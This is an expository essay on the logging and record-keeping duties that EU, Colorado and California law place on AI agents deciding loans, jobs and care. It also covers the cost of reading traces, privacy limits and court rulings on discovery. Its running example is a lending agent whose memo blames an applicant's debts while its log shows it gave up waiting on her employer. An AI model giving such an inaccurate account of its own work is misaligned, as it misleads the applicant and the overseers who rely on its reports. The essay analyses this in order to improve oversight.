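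Article 19 requires the developer to keep any of these logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both limits could hurt an applicant. If she complains in the eighth month, the log of the bank's refusal may already be gone. And if the agent runs on its developer's servers, the bank may control few of the logs, even though her dispute is with the bank. However, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and a bank that grants five-year car loans would have trouble arguing that six months is enough. Financial institutions must also keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires of them.

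By contrast, the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation of a system's design for ten years. An investigator in the third year could therefore find out how the developer built and tested the agent, but perhaps not what it did with one woman's application.

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant it. The deployer needs a record of some kind to answer, but the article doesn't specify one. It also doesn't require specific principal reasons, as US law does for adverse-action notices, so explaining the "main elements" might require more or less than those notices do.

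The AI Act's logging articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because it sits in a different chapter but depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system. For now, a European bank that keeps no special log of its lending agent is probably not breaching the AI Act, though data protection and banking law still apply to the bank.

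Cars provide an older example of a record-keeping duty that applies only to machines. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. No rule requires human drivers to keep a similar log. New cars in the EU must carry a crash recorder, which saves a few seconds of data such as speed and braking, but that requirement applies to the car, whoever is driving.

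The lane-keeping recorder exists mainly to settle who was in charge at a given moment, which could not be in question while every car had one driver. In lending, the same question arises constantly when an agent prepares a refusal, passes it to a reviewer and then sends the letter. If the log shows that the agent asked for a decision at 14:05 and that the reviewer opened the case at 14:20, an investigator at least knows whose mistake to look for. But a record of handovers would not explain the refusal, just as the car's recorder does not explain a manoeuvre.

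### When software influences a decision in Colorado

Colorado has the most detailed new rules for decisions about individuals. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* that the new act leaves out the earlier one's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. The remaining duties are mostly to inform individuals. The act does not require a bank to study how its agent treats different groups, and letters to individuals are a poor substitute for such a study.

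The act applies when the output of an automated system "materially influences" a decision. To do so, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The act also excludes calculators, databases and tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review.

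The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and published a first draft in August and an interim draft on 6 October. At the time of the public hearing on 26 October the final version had not appeared, so details may still change. Jordan Crenshaw describes the interim draft's test for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft presumes influence if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. Applied to the car loan, the act and the interim draft would give roughly these results:

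| How the bank refuses the applicant | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| The officer reads the file and works out the debt ratio on a calculator | No |
| The officer reads software's summary of the file, then refuses | Probably not, if the software only summarised |
| The agent recommends refusal and the officer agrees | Yes, unless the bank rebuts the presumption |
| The agent recommends approval and the officer refuses | Not presumed, so it would depend on evidence of influence |
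| The agent refuses the loan by itself | Yes |

The second row is a weak point. A summary that mentions the applicant's four months in the job but omits the six years without a missed payment can get an application rejected as surely as a recommendation to refuse it. The bank could call the tool a summariser and have no duties to the applicant under the act. Checking whether the summary was fair would require both the summary and the original file, and the act probably doesn't require the bank to keep either one if the tool falls outside it.

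Businesses have opposed the provision in the third row the most. Crenshaw argues that the draft confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds still triggers the presumption. The better the software, the more often a good reviewer will agree with it, so the test "penalizes accuracy". He also thinks that it removes an incentive to have people review decisions.

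He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If the agent and the officer would each refuse 95 of the same 100 applicants, the bank has to treat all 95 refusals as influenced by the agent unless it can show otherwise. But this presumption only decides who must produce the evidence, and the bank has all of it. The applicant can't know whether the officer read the pay slips before seeing the agent's recommendation. Doctors in the Pakistani trial reasoned worse when the AI's advice was wrong, which suggests that when a reviewer agrees with an AI, the AI has often influenced the decision.

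According to Crenshaw, the bank can rebut the presumption with proof of an independent review of substantial information, other evidence from the time of the decision, or a hard cut-off that it applies consistently. The first two could give banks a reason to keep better records. If the officer notes her provisional decision before she opens the agent's recommendation, the bank has the kind of evidence it needs.

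The cut-off is more troubling. The bank's 45% ceiling probably doesn't qualify, because it allows exceptions. If the bank refused everyone above the ceiling, it might no longer have to explain the software's role, and the applicant with six clean years would lose her only chance of approval. The Chamber wants to go further and exclude all tools that apply fixed rules set by humans. By contrast, the August draft presumed that an output influenced the decision whenever it limited the available options or set a threshold, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026).

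Colorado's act requires nothing when a person alone decides to refuse an applicant. This matters less in lending, because Regulation B gives the applicant a notice either way. But a landlord who reads a tenant's application and turns her down himself has to give her a notice under federal law only if something like a credit report contributed. If he relies on a program's score instead, Colorado's act requires him to give her a disclosure, a chance to correct her data and perhaps a human review. She is therefore better off, at least on paper, when he uses the program. That is a double standard, but she would object to how little the landlord has to explain when he decides alone, and relaxing the rule for software wouldn't help her.

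### What the refused applicant gets

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the bank must give the applicant a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain her rights and how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The General Assembly's text doesn't mention the principal reasons for the decision. The attorney general's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires the bank to give specific and accurate principal reasons. Much as under Regulation B, citing "internal standards or policies" is not enough.

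Colorado's draft is stricter than Regulation B in a few respects. If a score was a principal reason, the bank must disclose the score and the data behind it. If the system drew an inference, such as guessing someone's income from her address, the disclosure must identify the inference and the facts it came from. A deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply. The CFPB took the same position on complex models in a circular it withdrew in 2025, so Colorado may be restoring as a state rule what federal guidance for lenders no longer contains.

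The draft's rule on missing information is the most useful part for the applicant whose employer never answered the agent's message. If a decision resulted from incomplete data, the bank has to disclose this and list what else it or its system would need. A letter that gave her debts as the reason would break this rule too. But the bank would have to accept the missing information from her only if she also asked for human review.

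Under the act, a lender can send a credit applicant a single notice if it meets both the federal adverse-action rules and Colorado's requirements. In the August draft's example, a lender refusing a personal loan can add the Colorado information about the system and the applicant's rights to its usual notice. But Regulation B lets a lender tell applicants that they may ask for the reasons instead of giving them in the notice, and the example doesn't clearly rule that out. Some applicants could therefore receive details about the agent, such as its version number, before they learn why they were refused.

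The draft would require the bank to name each data broker, employer or database, including the original source if a broker had obtained the data elsewhere. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many vendors and wants to disclose categories instead, such as "public records". He may well be right about the brokers' own sources, but his objection is less convincing for the agent's lookups, since its log should contain an entry for every database it searched. Someone given only a category also wouldn't know which company to write to about a cleared $300 debt that is still listed.

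She can have that debt corrected. Under the act, she gets instructions for requesting her data and correcting factual errors in it, but the right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the agent counted the $300 in her debt ratio, correcting the debt is enough to justify a new decision. If it used her correct address to predict that she would default, she has nothing to correct. The interim draft would at least let her see such a score. Crenshaw objects that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out how a lender's model operates.

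Her other remedy is "meaningful human review", which the bank must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act defines this review well. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not default to that output. Someone who approves a refusal every two minutes would fail this test. But the commercial qualification is an obvious loophole, since a lender could argue that an hour of a trained officer's time is unreasonable for a $500 loan.

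The bank must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after the decision, 11 months longer than Regulation B requires for consumer credit. Under the act, these records "may include" version identifiers, lists of changes and documentation of measures to reduce risk. The corresponding list for developers uses "include" without the "may". Neither list mentions the documents the agent read, the steps it took or the text of its instructions. A careful bank would keep these anyway, because it could hardly prove that its stated reasons were accurate without them. But the wording would let a careless bank keep only a version number and a copy of the letter, and argue that the act required nothing more.

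Nobody is very likely to test that argument soon. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and record duties, and the act creates no new right for applicants to sue. Until 2030, he must usually offer a company 60 days to fix a violation before he takes action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general intends to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and complains that this promise isn't binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have urged stronger rules.

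Colorado's act exempts hospitals, clinics and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in their decisions about employment. They need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but a hospital that uses software to decide who qualifies for discounted care must give the patient a fuller disclosure. If an agent wrote charts or recommended treatment in a Denver hospital, the hospital's ordinary record rules would apply. Those rules are stricter than the act on contents and deadlines, but they were not written with software in mind.

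### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but their threshold is higher than Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A system is not covered if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A recommendation reviewed this way could therefore require disclosure in Colorado but nothing in California. California also exempts smaller companies, while Colorado's act has no minimum company size.

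Where the California rules do apply, they give people more rights. A person can ask how the system processed her information, including its parameters and the specific output it produced about her. To answer, the business needs a record of that output, not just a general description of the software. Businesses must also generally let her opt out of the automated decision beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions systems.

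An employer that wants to rely on the exemption for human involvement should be able to show from its records that its reviewer analysed more than the output. The exemption therefore gives employers a reason, absent from the rules for fully automated systems, to document their reviewers' work.

A separate set of California civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, requires employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for at least four years. This includes the data that went into the system, the results that came out and any data used to adapt the system to that employer. The same four-year minimum applies to applications and personnel files when people make the decision.

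A recruiter who sorts 300 applications into three piles may leave no record except the applications and a shortlist. If an agent ranks the same 300, the rule requires the employer to save every rank and the information that produced it. An investigator can then check, for instance, whether applicants over 50 consistently ranked lower than younger applicants with similar experience, which would be hard to do from the recruiter's piles. The rule is well suited to finding such patterns, and investigators don't have to rely on the agent's own explanation. But it doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to a statement of reasons. The saved records also wouldn't show that the agent had skipped half of a CV unless they included a log of its steps, and an employer could reasonably read the rule as either covering or excluding that log.

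### Proposals for agents' logs

The laws were mostly written for systems that produce a score or a recommendation, while technical proposals come closer to covering what an agent does. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says developers should build in auditability, and it calls for logs that include rejected plans. Such a log might show that the loan agent considered asking a manager for an exception and dropped the idea, which none of the laws requires a bank to record. But the model's own text may be an unreliable record of the plans it rejected, and the Consensus is a statement of research priorities with no binding force.

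An individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, proposes a common format for an AI agent's audit trail. Each entry would identify the agent, the action and the result, and the entries would be linked so that tampering could be detected. Anyone may submit such a draft, which has no formal standing at the IETF and expires after six months unless its author renews it or the IETF adopts it.

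A shared format would still make agents' logs easier to examine, though no format can make the software record every action. A bank that has used agents from three vendors may have three kinds of log, and an examiner would have to learn all of them. With one format, she could search every vendor's logs for lookups of the same employer, and the files would stay readable after a vendor went out of business. She would also notice an empty field more easily than a missing line in an unfamiliar file.

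None of these laws expressly requires a deployer to compare an agent's log with a record that someone else keeps, or to test the agent's stated reasons by running altered files through it. Colorado's draft comes closest to requiring such tests, because a bank that never tests its agent will find it hard to know whether its letters are accurate. The laws also don't require a bank to preserve its ability to run the same model again, so it may still have the version numbers it keeps for Colorado when it can no longer run any of the models they identify.

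## The costs of recording too much

A bank that wants to rerun its refusals and check its agent's logs has to keep far more records than any current law requires. When others complain about the burden, people who favour strict standards for agents reply that an agent's log costs almost nothing to make.

### Cheap to write

Documentation rules for people account for how long writing takes. A loan officer who typed out every search, call and passing thought might write 30,000 words for each application. At 40 words a minute, that would take twelve and a half hours, so the bank accepts half a page. Clinicians already finish their notes after hours under rules that require much less than such a complete record.

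An agent generates its 30,000 words while it does the work. As plain text they take up about 180 kilobytes, so 10,000 such traces would fit on an ordinary phone. If the bank excused the officer from keeping a full record only because of the cost, that reason no longer applies when the agent replaces her. On this view, the long list of things that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends developers capture looks reasonable.

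The argument is right about the cost of making and storing a log, and it holds for logs that are opened only in a dispute. A person reading 200 words a minute needs two and a half hours to read one trace, which is reasonable when an applicant contests the refusal of an $18,000 loan. But the bank also needs someone to search its records for mistakes that nobody has complained about.

### Expensive to read

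Traces of 10,000 decisions contain 300 million words. Reading them all would take 25,000 hours, which is about a year's work for 14 people. The bank could have its staff read a 300-word summary of each decision instead, or a random 1% of the full traces. Either would take one person about six weeks.

| What staff read | Hours | What they would miss |
|---|---:|---|
| Every full trace | 25,000 | Whatever tired readers skim over |
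| Every summary | 250 | Anything the agent omitted or got wrong in its summary |
| A random 1% of full traces | 250 | Most faults that affect only a few files |

In the earlier example, the agent misread 200 pay slips. The summaries cover all 200 but, like the agent's memos, state the wrong income as fact. The 1% sample would contain two of the misread slips on average, and the reader could see the originals. But there is a 13% chance that it would contain none, and if the fault had affected only 10 files, that chance would be 90%.

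The bank can do better by choosing part of its sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to oversample rare but important cases, and to read cases near a pass mark, runs that hit a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The bank might read 50 random traces and 50 chosen ones, including applicants just above the 45% debt ceiling and files that the agent closed when its hour ran out. It should estimate its overall error rate from the random half, because the chosen half will contain more errors than usual.

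Ordinary software can find every misread pay slip by checking one field, but it is less reliable on prose. Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" to find cases in which agents had refused to carry out security tests. They found a few, but the agents had refused in too many ways for a list of words to catch every case.

An AI model can read all 10,000 traces. If it flags 3% of them and a person spends ten minutes checking the passage behind each flag, the checking takes 50 hours. If it flags 30%, the checking takes 500 hours, twice as long as reading the sample. To learn what the model missed, someone also has to read some unflagged traces in full, and reading 50 of them would take another 125 hours.

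The number of errors an AI reviewer flags depends heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for errors in 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. They then had one model review 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% when they told it to reject anything it reasonably could, and 79% under a lenient instruction. A bank could therefore reduce its agent's reported errors about eightfold by rewording the reviewer's prompt, without improving the agent's records.

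Under the strict standard, a physician agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But the physician also thought the AI reviewers had wrongly rejected nine important-looking errors. A companion study by the same team, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, examines whether AI judges notice what a note leaves out. Its title suggests that a model might not notice a skipped employer check, so the bank should test for required steps with ordinary software.

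Traces are also getting longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single AI research project, done mostly by helper agents, that generated almost 13 million tokens. A person would need roughly 800 hours to read them. Pilditch and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that AI judges can replace "unread transcripts with unverifiable claims", and that agreement between judges doesn't prove them right. Their software therefore links each label a judge assigns to the part of the transcript it came from. With such links, a person can check a label in minutes, so AI readers make full logs much more useful, provided the bank still pays for the checking.

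### Other people's data

A loan officer who reads three months of bank statements sees payments to a clinic, a trade union and a church, but copies none of this into her memo. An agent's trace may contain the statements in full, perhaps several times over, along with a manager's message that a colleague is off sick. A hospital agent's log would hold patients' symptoms and test results. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete log a "high-value target" for this reason, and Shi and DiFranzo add that such a log can expose private data to developers and auditors who don't need it.

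So a full log can fall short of the human standard as well as exceed it. The US code of ethics for social workers requires them to leave out private information that isn't directly relevant, and a log that copies everything breaks that rule in every file.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this restraint a legal requirement. Its data minimisation principle lets an organisation process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and its storage limitation principle lets the organisation keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied both principles to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The guidance warns that keeping lots of data "just in case" can conflict with these principles, according to Inside Privacy's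 *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. It also notes that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to an agent's logs.

Retention duties conflict with the GDPR's limits on keeping personal data less than they seem to. A law that requires a bank to keep certain records for a certain time gives the bank a lawful reason to keep them, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where such a law requires the records. That law doesn't justify keeping the rest of the trace, however. In practice, the GDPR itself requires some logging because, as the law firm Osborne Clarke points out, an organisation that can't reconstruct where data went will struggle to show that it used no more than it needed.

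A European bank could satisfy both kinds of duty by splitting up the trace:

| Part of the trace | What the bank keeps | When it deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and database replies | One copy of each, which few staff can open | When the legal retention period ends |
| Steps | Times, tools and results, with a case number instead of a name and links instead of copies | At the same time |
| Reasoning text | The full text, locked unless there is a complaint or an audit | When the time for complaints has passed |
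| Copies on the model vendor's servers | Nothing | Immediately |

The Spanish guidance supports much of this. It calls for pseudonyms in records and set retention periods, according to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*. It also advises deletion periods for each category of data, and a "no log" policy for components such as the language model when one system serves several purposes (NAVEX's *A Closer Look at Spain's Agentic AI and Data Protection Guidance*). If the vendor follows a "no log" policy, the bank still has its own copy.

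Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log also breaks the log's chain of fingerprints. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a way to avoid this. When an agent sends an email, the software calculates a fingerprint of the full message. The permanent log holds only that fingerprint and a few harmless details, such as the domain of the recipient's address. The message stays in ordinary storage, where the company can delete it. Until then, an auditor who gets the message can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the message is the one the agent sent.

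The design runs only in a few private pilots and has limits. The customer's own software calculates the fingerprint, so the log's operator has to trust that software. Oswal reports that an early version of one filter kept the identifier it was supposed to remove. A fingerprint of something very short, such as a salary, offers little protection because anyone can try every likely salary until one matches.

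Redacting identifying details can make records less useful and still leave people identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, made faulty agent workflows with invented customers and gave a repair program different versions of the traces. With complete traces, the program produced correct results in all 210 faulty cases. After software removed text that looked like email addresses and account keys, the repair program produced correct results in 140. A matching program could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 traces, often from an encoded address that the redaction had missed.

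Two other versions did much better. One gave each customer a pseudonym, and the other reported only comparisons, such as whether the records belonged to the customer who asked for them. With either version, the repair program fixed all 210 cases and the matching program identified nobody. For the bank, the comparison might be "income used matches income on slip: no", which an outside engineer can act on without seeing anyone's pay.

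Even so, an attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of 240 traces, whichever version Xu and colleagues used. Removing some of the counts from the comparison version stopped this. The bank should therefore treat pseudonymous logs as personal data, as the GDPR already does.

### Records nobody chose to make

If a refused applicant sues in the United States, her lawyer can demand relevant documents from the bank, a process called discovery. In *The Documentation Paradox*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog in July 2026, Patrick Meson, a senior lawyer at the bank Société Générale, argues that AI has created a dilemma for companies facing such demands. The law increasingly protects companies that can produce good records. For example, directors defend their oversight with board minutes, and a Texas law offers a defence to companies that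 can show they followed a federal framework for managing AI risks. But companies' AI tools also create records that nobody decided to make. A meeting that used to produce one set of approved minutes may now leave a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of actions, a history of prompts and several drafts.

These versions can contradict each other. Meson worries that a transcript will preserve a careless aside, which a lawyer can later quote out of context. That concern is fair for a board meeting but weaker in the car loan case, where the memo cites the applicant's debts and the log shows that the agent gave up on hearing from her employer after an hour. The contradiction is her best evidence, and the bank could have avoided it by writing a truthful memo.

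Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must also stop deleting relevant records, including extra logs it never meant to keep. Meson cites *Epic Games v. Google*, in which a court sanctioned Google over unmonitored automatic deletion.

The law on legal privilege is less settled. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the separate work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) found that neither covered 31 documents that an executive facing fraud charges had created with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to pass data to others, and the executive's lawyers had not asked him to use it. Rakoff added that the answer on privilege might have been different if they had.

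A week before that opinion, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) had reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, ruling for a woman who was suing without a lawyer. Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons" and held that using ChatGPT didn't give up work-product protection, because it didn't make her opponent likely to obtain her material. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, where the plaintiff also had no lawyer. But she ordered him to name the AI tool he had used with the company's confidential information, and barred him from putting such information into mainstream AI tools.

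Differences between the cases explain part of the split. Warner and Morgan were acting as their own lawyers in civil cases, where the federal rule protects a party's own preparation. Heppner had lawyers and was facing criminal charges. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) points out that precedent from Rakoff's appeal court covers only material prepared by lawyers or at their request. Critics of Rakoff's decision say he treated Claude as a person receiving a confidence, when it is closer to a word processor. A Texas business court has since sided with *Warner* and *Morgan*, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

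The applicant's lawyer could probably get a lending agent's ordinary log under any of these rulings, because the log is neither a request for legal advice nor preparation for a lawsuit. The bank faces more risk later, if a manager asks a public chatbot whether the refusal was legal, or if the agent can open a folder of lawyers' advice and copies some into its trace. The bank can prevent both by restricting access to the chatbot and the folder, without shortening the lending log.

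Keeping too few records is also risky. In an environmental lawsuit, a historian testifying as an expert used AI "as a sieve" to find relevant documents. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that her side must disclose the prompts her team used to choose documents for her, because they were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete set, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The ruling concerns expert witnesses, but the reasoning also fits lending agents, since an agent's choice of which documents to open shapes its decision.

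### Choosing the record in advance

Meson proposes that companies decide beforehand, for each use of AI, which version is the official record and which material is disposable. They would delete the disposable material on a fixed schedule, unless the law requires them to keep it or they expect a lawsuit. This is better than what some firms do now. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators as deliberately vague about which AI outputs count as records, and says that some organisations keep output from Microsoft's Copilot for longer because they don't know how regulators will react. In Europe, that comes close to the "just in case" storage that the Spanish authority warns about.

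The obvious objection is that a company could classify as disposable any record that could be used against it. Suppose the bank makes the memo its official record and deletes every log after 30 days. The applicant believes the letter about her debts, pays off a credit card and applies again three months later. A second refusal makes her suspicious, but the bank has already deleted the log that recorded the one-hour limit. The bank followed its schedule and had no reason to expect a lawsuit, so it met Meson's conditions, unless a court reads Regulation B's retention rule as covering the log.

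Meson also suggests an alternative, mainly for routine meetings and work product: a named person approves the AI's summary as the record, and the raw material expires. This removes contradictions, but for a refusal it would do so by deleting the evidence that the memo was wrong.

Zhao also wants people to agree in advance which records count, so that an auditor can test a claim against them. The two ideas are compatible if the bank has to choose records that could prove it wrong. For a refusal, those include the log of steps, the documents and the instructions in force, as well as the memo. The bank can discard duplicates and unused drafts of the letter. Someone outside the lending department should approve the list, and the bank should keep a dated copy so that an examiner can check whether it reclassified any records as disposable just after complaints began.

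### When an agent can keep less

Some human notes exist only to remind a colleague to do something. A loan officer going on holiday writes, "Employer closed until Monday, ring then, ask for Dana." An agent can schedule the call and delete the reminder afterwards, because the log records the call. Doctors also copy old findings into new notes to save the next doctor from looking them up. An agent can link to the original instead, which also avoids repeating an old error under a new date. The link has to work for human readers too, or the next doctor will be worse off than with a copy.

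Agents can also keep fewer records when a step is easy to undo. If an agent renames a file or drafts an email that nobody has sent, the bank needs a way to reverse the change but hardly needs an explanation. But the step has to be reversible for the person it affects, and somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Moving an application to a slower queue takes one click to undo, but the applicant may lose the car while she waits.

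When little is at stake, a short entry can replace a written note. A clerk who refunds a $2 fee might write a sentence explaining why. An agent could record the account, the amount, the time, its own version number and a code for the reason, without a memo or saved reasoning. It should still record every request, because small errors add up when one agent handles every case. If it wrongly refuses 10,000 of these refunds, customers lose $20,000, and hardly any will complain about $2. With a short entry for each request, a simple program can find all those customers and repay them.
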